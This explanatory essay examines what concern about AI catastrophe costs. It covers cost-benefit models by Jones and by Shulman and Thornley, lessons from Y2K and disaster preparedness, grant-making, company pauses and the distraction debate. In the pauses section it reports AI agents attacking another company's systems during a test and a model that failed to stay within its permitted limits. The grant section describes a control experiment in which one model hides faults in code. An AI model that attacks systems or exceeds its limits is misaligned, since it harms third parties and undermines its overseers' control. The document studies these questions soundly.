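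In slides from August 2025, Jones restates the baseline as spending a year's GDP to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That costs about $85,000 a person but is worth about $25,000. The mismatch arises because equation (6) includes the effect of ten years' spending but only one year's lost consumption. Including all ten years of cost divides the benefit side by ten, so each budget corresponds to a risk ten times larger, and the threshold rises from 0.24% to about 2.4%.

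The table gives the best budget for several risks, as a share of GDP a year for ten years.

| Risk over the decade | Where the figure could come from | Equation (6) as published | With ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly | 0% | 0% |
| 0.39% | AI experts' 3% by 2100, spread evenly | 5.6% | 0% |
| 1% | Jones's baseline | 15.8% | 0% |
| 3% | AI experts' 3%, all in this decade | 27.4% | 2.7% |
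| 10% | Median researcher in the 2024 survey, all in this decade | 39.5% | 15.8% |

With the correction, most of the ten million simulations would also give a budget of zero, because none has a risk above 2%, and at risks that low only unusually effective spending would be worthwhile. Removing a 1% risk entirely is still worth $100,000 a person, but that doesn't justify a budget of 15.8%, given how little Jones assumes each dollar reduces the risk. In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of the cases he considers. He ended the August slides more modestly, saying it was straightforward to justify a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion.

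### How much risk a dollar removes

Whether even $100 billion is justified depends on how effective the spending would be, which is the input with the least evidence behind it. Jones's paper contains two guesses about effectiveness, and they lead to opposite conclusions. If funders doubled the $1.85 billion they expected to give to AI safety in 2026 and kept giving at that level for a decade, the extra cost would be $18.5 billion.

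The 1.8% calculation rests on a guess that doubling the money lowers the risk by 0.7% of its current level. A 1% risk would fall by 0.007 of a percentage point, which would save about 23,500 Americans on average, at roughly $790,000 each. The 15.8% budget rests on a curve where the first dollars do the most good, but even they reduce the risk at a rate of only about 0.35 of a percentage point per year's GDP, or about $25 million per life saved. An agency that values a life at $10 million would fund the reduction in the first case but not in the second.

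The two guesses also assume different things about small budgets. If a 1% rise in spending always removes the same percentage of the risk, the first few dollars are extremely effective and some spending is always worthwhile. On the curve, the first dollars are only somewhat more effective than later ones, so the best amount to spend can be zero. AI safety has too short a history for anyone to know which assumption is closer to the truth.

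Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also notes that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. Gan models a regulator who promises both to cap that risk each month and to limit how long AI development may be delayed. In the worked example, research has to cut the danger from the final AI model by a factor of about 57. That takes at least 17 months with all of a company's computing power, and the regulator can allow 30. If the research is half as productive as assumed, it takes 34 months and no plan can keep both promises. The assumed productivity comes from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

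There is little evidence to replace such judgements. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm, and their effectiveness varies over time and between uses. A developer can count how often a safeguard blocks a dangerous request, but estimating how much that changes the probability of extinction requires a theory of how extinction would happen, which is the original source of the disagreement.

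*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a planner acting for everyone would pay a great deal to prevent human extinction, even if the risk were low. That is a reason to value safety highly, but a ministry can't use it to judge whether a particular programme is worth the money.

### A priced list of measures

Shulman and Thornley wrote their chapter for a book on longtermism, the view that people should be particularly concerned with how humanity's distant future goes. But they argue that governments shouldn't rely on longtermism, because voters would reject the extreme sacrifices it would justify. They start from measures a government could fund, and think the interests of people alive today are enough to justify them.

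Their list covers pandemics, nuclear war and AI. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, nuclear agreements, and research on AI safety and governance. They project a cost of less than $400 billion over ten years and calculate the benefit as follows:

1. The package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills at least five billion people, by 0.1 of a percentage point over the decade.
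2. Five billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 of a point. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years, because the benefit comes later than the cost, leaves $646 billion.

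About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive today. Those life-years are worth roughly $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if benefits to everyone else are ignored. Most of these assumptions are deliberately conservative. With a standard value of life, a lower discount rate and their best guess of a 0.5-percentage-point reduction in risk, Shulman and Thornley estimate that the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

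However, they assert the first step without evidence, asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The package stops being worthwhile if it reduces the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. At a reduction of 0.1 percentage points, it costs $2.2 million for each American life saved, so they are assuming that spending is more than ten times as effective as it is on Jones's curve.

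AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the package's costs, which Shulman and Thornley put at about $320 billion in total. Most of the rest goes on pandemics, and they point out that those measures would pay for themselves merely by making another Covid-19 less likely, so someone sceptical about AI risk could still support almost all of the spending.

The AI item costs so little that even a small reduction in risk would justify it. By the same harsh arithmetic, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by one in 65,000. Someone who rejects a budget of 1% of GDP could still accept that such a reduction is achievable, although this too is a guess. But at the rate private donors expected to spend in 2026, they would spend $10 billion in less than six years, so a government would now have to ask what a second $10 billion would add.

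### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones cites the pandemic as evidence that people will pay on this scale. Faced with a disease that had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, Americans limited their economic activity so much that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. He argues that a similar effort could be worthwhile if the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least as large.

He cautions that the pandemic was fairly short and that there is "little sense" that 4% was the right amount. Using an earlier model, he and two colleagues had estimated that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. The gap between 28% and 4% might mean that Americans did too little, that lockdowns could prevent only some of the deaths, or that the value of a statistical life exaggerates what people will give up when the risk is large.

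In *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) adds that people who stayed at home during the Covid-19 pandemic mainly protected themselves, and a government that paid for a vaccine could give it to its own citizens first. Protection from extinction can't be reserved for those who pay for it. The pandemic's death toll was also visible within weeks, and people could see whether their precautions were working. With AI, they would be making sacrifices for a decade against a danger that might never have existed.

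Chevalier thinks asteroids are a closer match, since a large one could kill everyone and deflecting it would protect every country. Her generous estimate of the American programme's cost is $3 billion, and she assumes that it halved the risk of a devastating impact. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 American lives on average, which implies a value of around $0.75 million per life. Jones's benchmark for the same period is $7.5 million. The halving is a guess, and if the risk fell by only 5%, the implied value would match his. Chevalier still concludes that the spending is probably low by the usual standard, even though asteroid defence is popular. In a 2023 survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't do it.

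### Why governments don't act on the results

Part of the answer is that US agencies have to analyse only what they propose. Since the Reagan administration, executive orders have required them to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations. An agency proposing a major rule on aircraft parts must analyse it, but no comparable order requires anyone to analyse a safety programme that nobody has proposed. Shulman and Thornley want governments to extend the method to catastrophes. They recognise that politicians and regulators have little incentive to do so, since voters would hardly notice a disaster that had been prevented.

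Chevalier is less confident that public pressure could correct this. Voters can't easily judge whether a government is spending enough on AI risk when the probability of disaster is subjective. She observed in September 2025 that Congress and the President had maintained planned 2026 spending on asteroid defence while reducing it on AI risk. Officials would have trouble helping voters decide, because a treasury can work with a range of $7 million to $16.5 million for the value of a life but can't set a budget from a range of zero to a sixth of GDP.

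Each country also has a reason to leave the work to others. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is worth only $646 billion to the United States, so a government that counts only the benefits to its own citizens should refuse. A group of countries that shared the bill would gain. Countries have not shared the cost of asteroid defence much. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing.

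AI is a harder case than asteroids because nobody profits from letting an asteroid hit. If rich countries pay for safety research, others can use the results for free. If rich countries slow down their own developers instead, Chevalier warns, others may speed up to win the business. Jones told Gilson that each AI company is in the same position and may keep racing because it believes that the race will go on without it and that it is probably safer than its rivals. He suggests taxing the specialised chips that AI needs and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax would raise money from the companies that create the risk, but a country that imposed it alone would give its competitors cheaper computing.

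## What does concern cost, and why is that hard to explain to an institution?

The cost of concern has five parts. Different people bear each of them, and most budgets show only the money.

| Cost | Who bears it | Where it shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Donors and taxpayers, and the people another grant would have helped | In the grant budget |
| Staff and attention | Applicants, reviewers and officials | Partly in salaries |
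| Delayed benefits | Patients, customers and workers who wait for a useful system | Rarely anywhere |
| Lost credibility | Those who gave the warning, and those who give the next one | In how people receive the next warning |
| Lost competitive ground | The company or country that slows down | In sales, mixed with many other causes |

Even the cost of choosing grants is easy to overlook. Manifund reports that the grant round Lightcone Commons adds a 5% fee to the money it moves, 3% for the platform and 2% for the evaluators. On the $45 million it expects to grant in its first round, the fee would be about $2.25 million before any discounts.

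The fee doesn't cover applicants' time. A small fund for research on corrigibility (whether an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off) gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round. If each application took two working days, the unsuccessful applicants spent over 180 working days applying. Many of them could presumably have spent that time on research.

### Benefits that arrive late

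Charles Jones weighed the benefits of advanced AI against the danger before he built his spending model. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance, each year people use it, that everyone dies. (A journal published the final version in 2024.) He says he made up the risk figures to show how the trade-off works:

1. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year.
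2. Another year of AI adds 10% to consumption and carries a 1% risk of losing everything. It is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10% ÷ 1%, or ten times annual consumption.
3. As people grow richer, extra goods matter less to them and staying alive matters more. The multiple rises from six towards ten, and at ten they should stop using the AI.

How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra consumption becomes less satisfying, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. People should use the AI for 40 years, until they consume 55 times as much, and accept a total extinction risk of one in three. If γ is 2, satisfaction levels off, and they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, they should never start, because the limit falls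 to five and a year of life is already worth six.

Jones also considers a one-time risk that people take when they first switch the AI on. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting if the death rate stays at 1% a year and if it falls to 0.5%.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2, even unlimited consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%. Longer lives would justify a much higher risk because, in Jones's model, people care about their total chance of dying, not whether cancer or AI kills them.

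The same assumption gives a rough estimate of the lives lost to delay. In a world of eight billion people, cutting the death rate by half a percentage point saves 40 million lives a year. Counting only those lives, waiting a year for such an AI is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. That is a sixth of the 3% risk that the median AI expert gave in the 2022 tournament, which is a lot to expect from one year of safety research.

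However, nobody has shown that AI would halve death rates, let alone immediately. New medicines need trials, and hospitals have to adopt them. Jones also notes that many people consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and they would want more caution than his model implies. His model leaves out safety research, and he says it may be best to delay until the risk can't be reduced any further. An online extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, does consider pauses. In 2025 its author reported that a coding error had hidden some cases in which a pause was the best choice.

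Delay harms some people more than others. Jones points out that extra income helps poor people most, so they should be more willing than rich people to take a risk for it. A ban that seems prudent to a well-paid official in a rich country could therefore be a bad choice for a farm labourer in a poor one.

An institution can easily name the people who lose when a product already exists and customers are waiting for it. But it can't name the patients who would miss out on a cancer drug that AI might have helped discover in 2035, just as it can't name the people whom safety research might save.

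### The year 2000 problem

Many early computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s, engineers and officials feared that failures would spread through banks, power stations and air traffic control on 1 January 2000. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put American spending on the problem at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion within the federal government. Slate reported worldwide estimates of $300 billion to $500 billion.

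Very little happened beyond some late Medicare payments, some double billing by credit card companies, and a spy satellite system that worked less well for a time. The Senate committee concluded that the spending had been necessary. A House subcommittee agreed, and its chairman argued that the boards of publicly traded companies would never have let them waste hundreds of millions of dollars on the problem, as Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports.

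The Australian economist John Quiggin had been one of the few Y2K sceptics in his country's press. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) concedes that the repairs prevented some minor problems but argues that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999, and Eastern European countries did almost nothing, yet their computers kept working. Boards may also have been poor judges of the spending, because a director would have found it harder to justify wrongly ignoring the warnings than overspending as many others did.

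An article in The Conversation replies that those who had not prepared benefited from software patches that other people wrote and distributed worldwide. The Senate committee suggested other reasons why few problems appeared abroad, including hurried repairs in the last two months of 1999. It also admitted that outsiders had known little about how much other countries relied on computers.

New Year's Day 2000 would have been uneventful whether the Y2K repairs had worked or the alarm had been false. Quiggin, in *Y2K*, recalls that "everyone claimed victory". To decide between the explanations, someone would have to compare similar systems that differed only in whether they had been repaired, and nobody seems to have done so. Slate found that no government, company or university had looked into whether the money was well spent. Companies also had little reason to report faults they had quietly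 fixed.

Gartner, a consultancy, expected 35% of the failures to occur during 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year. No critical system was reported to have failed that year, so Quiggin thinks that the best forecast for 2000 was no critical failures either, and that it would have been cheaper to fix faults as they appeared. That doesn't follow for systems that engineers had already repaired. But in surveys before the rollover, over 70% of companies had already had date-related faults, and the public had noticed almost none of them, so the bug was real but many companies could deal with it after it struck.

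Testing had also shown that some of the alarm was excessive. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of the chips built into machinery to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

People who had warned about the problem lost credibility anyway. In one survey of 1,750 computing professionals and consumers after the date had passed, 63% thought the problem had been mostly hype. Quiggin found that over 100 of the 160 news stories that mentioned the problem in October 2003 either treated it as an unfounded scare or referred to the boom and slump in equipment sales. Forecasters of AI catastrophe can expect similar treatment even if their numbers are right. If the true risk is 5%, there will be no catastrophe in 19 cases out of 20, and people will probably remember an accurate forecaster as an alarmist.

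Institutions spent heavily to prevent year 2000 computer failures even though success would be invisible, so invisibility can't be the only obstacle to funding. The year 2000 problem had a known cause and a fixed date, and each vulnerable system had an owner. A manager could tell the board in June 1999 that engineers had checked 80% of the company's programs and would finish by October, but nobody can report progress on preventing loss of control of AI in that way.

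### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, measured how much credit American voters give for preventing natural disasters. They combined federal spending records, disaster damage data and the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, covering most of the country's 3,141 counties. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, so a county that often floods or always votes Republican wouldn't distort the result.

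Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, and each extra vote cost roughly $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 prices.

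Healy and Malhotra estimate the value of preparedness as follows:

1. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%.
2. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49.4 million.
3. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so the extra 1% cost $6.7 million.
4. Dividing the saving by the cost gives $7.37 of damage avoided per dollar in a single cycle.
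5. Flood walls wear out, and money saved later is worth less today, so each further cycle's savings count for about a third less than the previous cycle's. Together they come to about $15 per dollar.

The $7.37 figure is an average for projects that the government chose to fund. If the government chose the best ones first, the next dollar would achieve less. The published standard error gives a plausible range of about $1.60 to $13, so preparedness pays for itself on average even at the low end.

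Healy and Malhotra's tests don't support the obvious explanation, that voters are shortsighted. The effects were similar when the researchers counted only spending in the year before an election. Preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term also won no votes, so the delay before projects finish isn't the main problem.

What mattered for relief was whether the money went to individuals. Payments to people, such as farmers who had lost crops, gained votes for the president's party, but money for shared needs such as clearing debris did not. Preparedness mostly pays for things that people share. (The estimate for preparedness money paid to individuals is too imprecise to show whether voters would reward it.)

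AI safety research is also a shared benefit. Even if research on loss of control succeeds, the minister who funded it can't point to individual recipients, as a minister can when compensating parents in the Dutch benefits scandal.

A more recent policy brief, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, challenges the idea that voters don't care, arguing that American legislators underestimate public interest in preparedness. Both findings could be right, because people may tell a researcher they support flood defences and still vote on something else. If legislators are misjudging the public, better polling could change their minds, so the problem is simpler than if voters really would punish them for spending on preparedness.

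### What goes on a grant form

Foundation staff report to trustees instead of voters, and they typically ask applicants what the project will produce, who will benefit and how success will be measured. These questions are easy for an applicant who wants to check hospital software but hard for one who wants to study how to control very capable AI, as these invented answers show.

| Question | Checks on hospital software | Research on controlling very capable AI |
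|---|---|---|
| What will you produce? | Reports on 20 hospitals | Experiments and papers, possibly showing that a method fails |
| Who will benefit? | Emergency patients at those hospitals | Everyone, but nobody in particular |
| How will you measure success? | Fewer dangerously ill patients ranked too low | No catastrophe, which is also the likeliest outcome without the grant |
| When will you know? | In two years | Possibly never |
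| What if we say no? | About 100 more deaths | Probably no difference that anyone could observe |

The control researcher can offer something countable instead. For example, the team could have one AI model hide faults in computer code and count how many a second model finds. A rise from 60% to 90% in the share of faults found is a real result that a programme officer can put in a report. But the result describes only today's models, and researchers may choose easier faults if funders reward higher percentages.

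Reviewers may also mark down unfamiliar ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned research proposals to expert reviewers at a leading university, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those close to their own expertise. Novel projects may deserve lower scores if they fail more often, and the experiment wasn't about AI. Still, both patterns would hurt research on loss of control over AI, where ideas are often new and the few people qualified to judge them work on similar problems.

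Many funders of long-term AI work avoid application forms. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research, that Astralis takes no unsolicited requests, and that the OpenAI Foundation has no way to apply for AI safety money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000–500,000 each, from which they can approve quick grants. A researcher they know may never have to name a beneficiary, but a stranger with an equally good idea may not be considered.

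The Long-Term Future Fund, which opened in 2017, did take applications from strangers, but in August 2026 it announced that it was closing. By then it was small, with $1.2 million in grants in 2025 and about $3.7 million left to give. One of its managers explains the decision in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*: other funders had entered the field, the managers had other work that seemed more valuable, and full-time grant-making left them too little contact with research.

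The manager also blamed "institutional friction", meaning legal and reputational risk. Some of the most promising grants went to individuals or for-profit companies, or paid for work close to political advocacy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and exposed the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund, to risk, so the manager gradually began to limit which grants to consider. The manager thinks the charity made a reasonable choice and calls their own objection a matter of preference, so this is weak evidence that institutions reject good work. But it does show that the charity would have faced any legal trouble from an unusual grant, while the benefit of safer AI would have gone to everyone.

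Other funders also worry about their reputations. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund consulted a panel of outside organisations on 30–35 grants whose overall effect was disputed. It also withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements.

The charity's new fund, the Transformative AI Fund, can still make the kinds of grants that caused friction, and staff are trying to make the process easier. In the launch post, EA Funds promises grants that are "early-stage, fast, and tolerant of failure". The fund has a new name because the departing manager thought the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, Giving What We Can says it can't rely on its evaluation of the old fund to judge the new one. When a fund's results are hard to measure, donors have to trust its staff, so a new team has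 to earn that trust again.

### Pauses inside AI companies

In 2026, safety concerns disrupted OpenAI's training and release plans. After its agents attacked another company's systems during a test, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a wider pause covering other training and some uses of its most capable models. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

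Anthropic reassigned about 150 engineers and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. If each engineer costs $500,000 a year, moving 150 of them for three months diverts almost $19 million of work, not counting the value of whatever they would have built. Customers also wait longer for that work, and some may buy from a rival.

Managers could justify these pauses more easily than a foundation can justify a grant, because they had seen the fault in their own systems and had the authority to stop. But they still can't prove the pauses were worthwhile. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have been harmless, OpenAI gave up a product for nothing, and it can't find out without releasing the model.

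Competition makes it harder for a company to pause development for safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company that is a year ahead can pause for three months and still lead. If its rivals are level, a pause loses it customers while they build much the same system, so the world may be hardly any safer.

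That is a serious argument against pausing alone, but every company in a close race can make it. Jones (2025) notes in the slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, that AI laboratories don't take full account of the risk they impose on everyone else. Suppose a pause would cost a company $1 billion and reduce the expected harm to the world by $10 billion, but only $10 million of that benefit would go to the company's owners. They would lose $990 million by pausing, though the world as a whole would gain $9 billion.

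Anthropic still paused some work six months after dropping the pledge. That pause was partial and lasted weeks, so it is weak evidence of whether the company would accept a long one while its rivals carried on. Dropping the pledge may also have hurt Anthropic's credibility, since outsiders now have less reason to believe a company's promise to stop even when stopping is expensive.

### The cost of doing nothing

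Sceptics argue that restrictions on AI impose definite losses in return for uncertain gains. An official who bans the release of an open model, for example, has to justify a visible loss by pointing to a disaster that might never have happened even without the ban.

Supporters of precautions reply that inaction also has a cost, although no budget records it as such. For example, if the US federal government had doubled the $195 million a year it spent on disaster preparedness, and the extra money had been only half as effective as the average, each year's increase would eventually have prevented about $1.5 billion of damage. The government later paid for some of that damage through relief, for which voters rewarded the president's party.

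Healy and Malhotra could make their estimate because floods and storms recur in thousands of counties, some better prepared than others. No one can compare worlds that did and didn't prepare for loss of control over AI, so supporters can say that inaction does harm, but not how much. That argument also doesn't show that any particular restriction would help.

Some of the losses that sceptics cite are also uncertain. Taking a popular product off the market harms people immediately, but the cures that a long pause might delay are a forecast, as is the catastrophe it might prevent. A ministry that demands strong evidence for one forecast should demand it for the other.

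Officials can make a precaution easier to defend by limiting its downsides in advance. If a ministry delays a system for six months, names the test that would end the delay and lists who will lose by it, critics can judge whether those downsides are reasonable, which they can't do if the ministry just promises to wait until the system is safe.

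## Does attention to long-term risk take resources from present harms?

Critics say that concern about long-term AI risk takes attention away from people whom AI already harms. This distraction claim covers three possibilities that need different evidence. Talk of long-term risk might make the public worry less about documented harms, steer legislators away from them, or draw money and researchers away from work on them.

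### The claim and its holders

The claim became prominent in the summer of 2023, when a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes in reply. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarise the editorial's reasons in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. According to the editorial, talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. Such talk also lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

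Loi, Müller and Spielkamp make the fullest case in their 2025 position paper for AlgorithmWatch. They say they take long-term risks seriously but object to a common way of ranking them, because if a calculation counts all future generations, even a tiny cut in the chance of extinction outweighs any violation of the rights of people alive today. They accept that safety and accountability research could in theory inform each other, but not while one framework "is designed to override the other".

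Loi and colleagues also think extinction is a convenient subject for AI companies. If AI stays controllable, a company keeps its profits, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter, so worrying about extinction costs investors nothing in the near term. The company can also look responsible by paying for safety research while avoiding accountability for harms such as a chatbot manipulating its users' emotions. As an example of political influence, they cite an Open Philanthropy programme that placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators who led the US Senate's work on AI policy.

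Critics in medical ethics say other subjects are also neglected, including who benefits from AI, how disadvantaged groups fare as society adopts it, and existential risks unrelated to AI.

The argument about future generations doesn't apply to funders who count only people alive today, and some of them would still put loss of control first. The argument about companies has exceptions too, because AI companies can gain from talk of either present harms or long-term risks, depending on what they sell. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and that many predictions about AI were speculative. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint. Meta was releasing its models openly at the time, so it stood to lose from laws against open release.

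Swoboda and colleagues test the claim by asking, for each supposed effect, whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI, for instance, grew almost eightfold in 2023, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. They conclude that the claim is largely unsupported but concede that some distraction is possible. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Their method also puts the burden of proof on the critics, since they often show only that nobody has established a step in the argument, not that the step is false.

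### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw the public's attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ only in content.

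Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed people's ratings of *immediate* harms. The adjusted P value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

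| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically clear. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points out of five in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. In Study 3, participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and rated the two about equal in impact.

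The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 was larger and didn't find the same fall. Its result for impact, +0.11 (unadjusted P = 0.45), implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. It could therefore have missed a small distraction effect, but probably not a large one. The paper's title makes a stronger claim than this evidence supports. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

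Rating two dangers is also easier than choosing between them. A participant can give both a nine, but voters and newspaper editors have to choose because they have only one vote or one front page. Reading five headlines in a few minutes may also not have the same effect as months of coverage.

Search data from 2023 cover a longer period. Swoboda and colleagues rely on Grunewald's analysis of these data. Grunewald worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people worried about existential risk than to their critics. Interest in existential risk jumped that spring after the release of GPT-4 and the call for a pause. Over the following months, Google searches for algorithmic bias and for most of the prominent critics and their organisations held steady or rose.

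Grunewald then tried to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of general excitement about AI. Most of the estimated effects were indistinguishable from zero. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra interest in existential risk. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3, and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Grunewald admitted that the model probably left out other causes, so the results are weak evidence in either direction.

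Together with the experiments, they make it unlikely that talk of long-term risk has greatly reduced public concern about present harms, but they can't show how senators spend committee time or how ministries divide their budgets. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap" even if the public still worries about them.

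### Law-making

The first big government initiatives after the spring of 2023 had different priorities. President Biden's October executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that talk of hypothetical harms diverts resources and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive".

The UK's AI Safety Summit in November fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said national governments and existing international bodies were better placed to deal with problems such as bias and misinformation. This division of labour is reasonable if governments and those bodies then do the work, but critics of present harms still got fewer of the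 summit's limited places.

American state legislatures provide a much larger sample. They passed 144 of the 1,208 AI bills introduced in 2025, according to MultiState.ai's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Of the new laws, 67 dealt with deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), and two, in California and New York, dealt with the safety of the most advanced AI models, known as frontier models.

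But deepfakes are only one present harm, and states made little progress on laws that might prevent another Dutch benefits scandal. Gluck, Do and Rice (2025), in *The State of State AI*, examined 210 bills that could affect private companies. About 12% concerned automated systems that make important decisions about people, compared with about 8% on AI safety or frontier models, but no state passed a new stand-alone law on high-risk decisions that year. Industry and free-market advocates had argued that broad AI laws would stifle innovation and make the United States less competitive.

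*Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. In 2026, Colorado greatly reduced the scope of the broad law it had passed in 2024.

This happened soon after the first frontier-model laws, but those laws do not seem to have been a distraction, since legislators mostly turned to other present-day problems. Of the 109 AI laws that states had passed by 1 July 2026, 14 covered companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. States passed another 28 laws on data centres. Only Illinois was close to adopting a new frontier-model law, while Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protections from the California and New York approach.

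Federal pressure is a more plausible explanation. In December 2025, President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome" and to consider withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order said the federal government should not override state laws on child safety or data centres. Babwah Brennen thinks this may have influenced what states passed, but that both subjects would have attracted attention anyway.

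The conduct of AI companies also doesn't suggest that talk of long-term risk is simply a way to avoid regulation. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI opposed earlier state bills on frontier models but endorsed the Illinois bill. A company may prefer one demanding law that all its large rivals must follow over many different laws, and it may also like the publicity. But a company that raised extinction only to distract legislators would be unlikely to want them to legislate about it.

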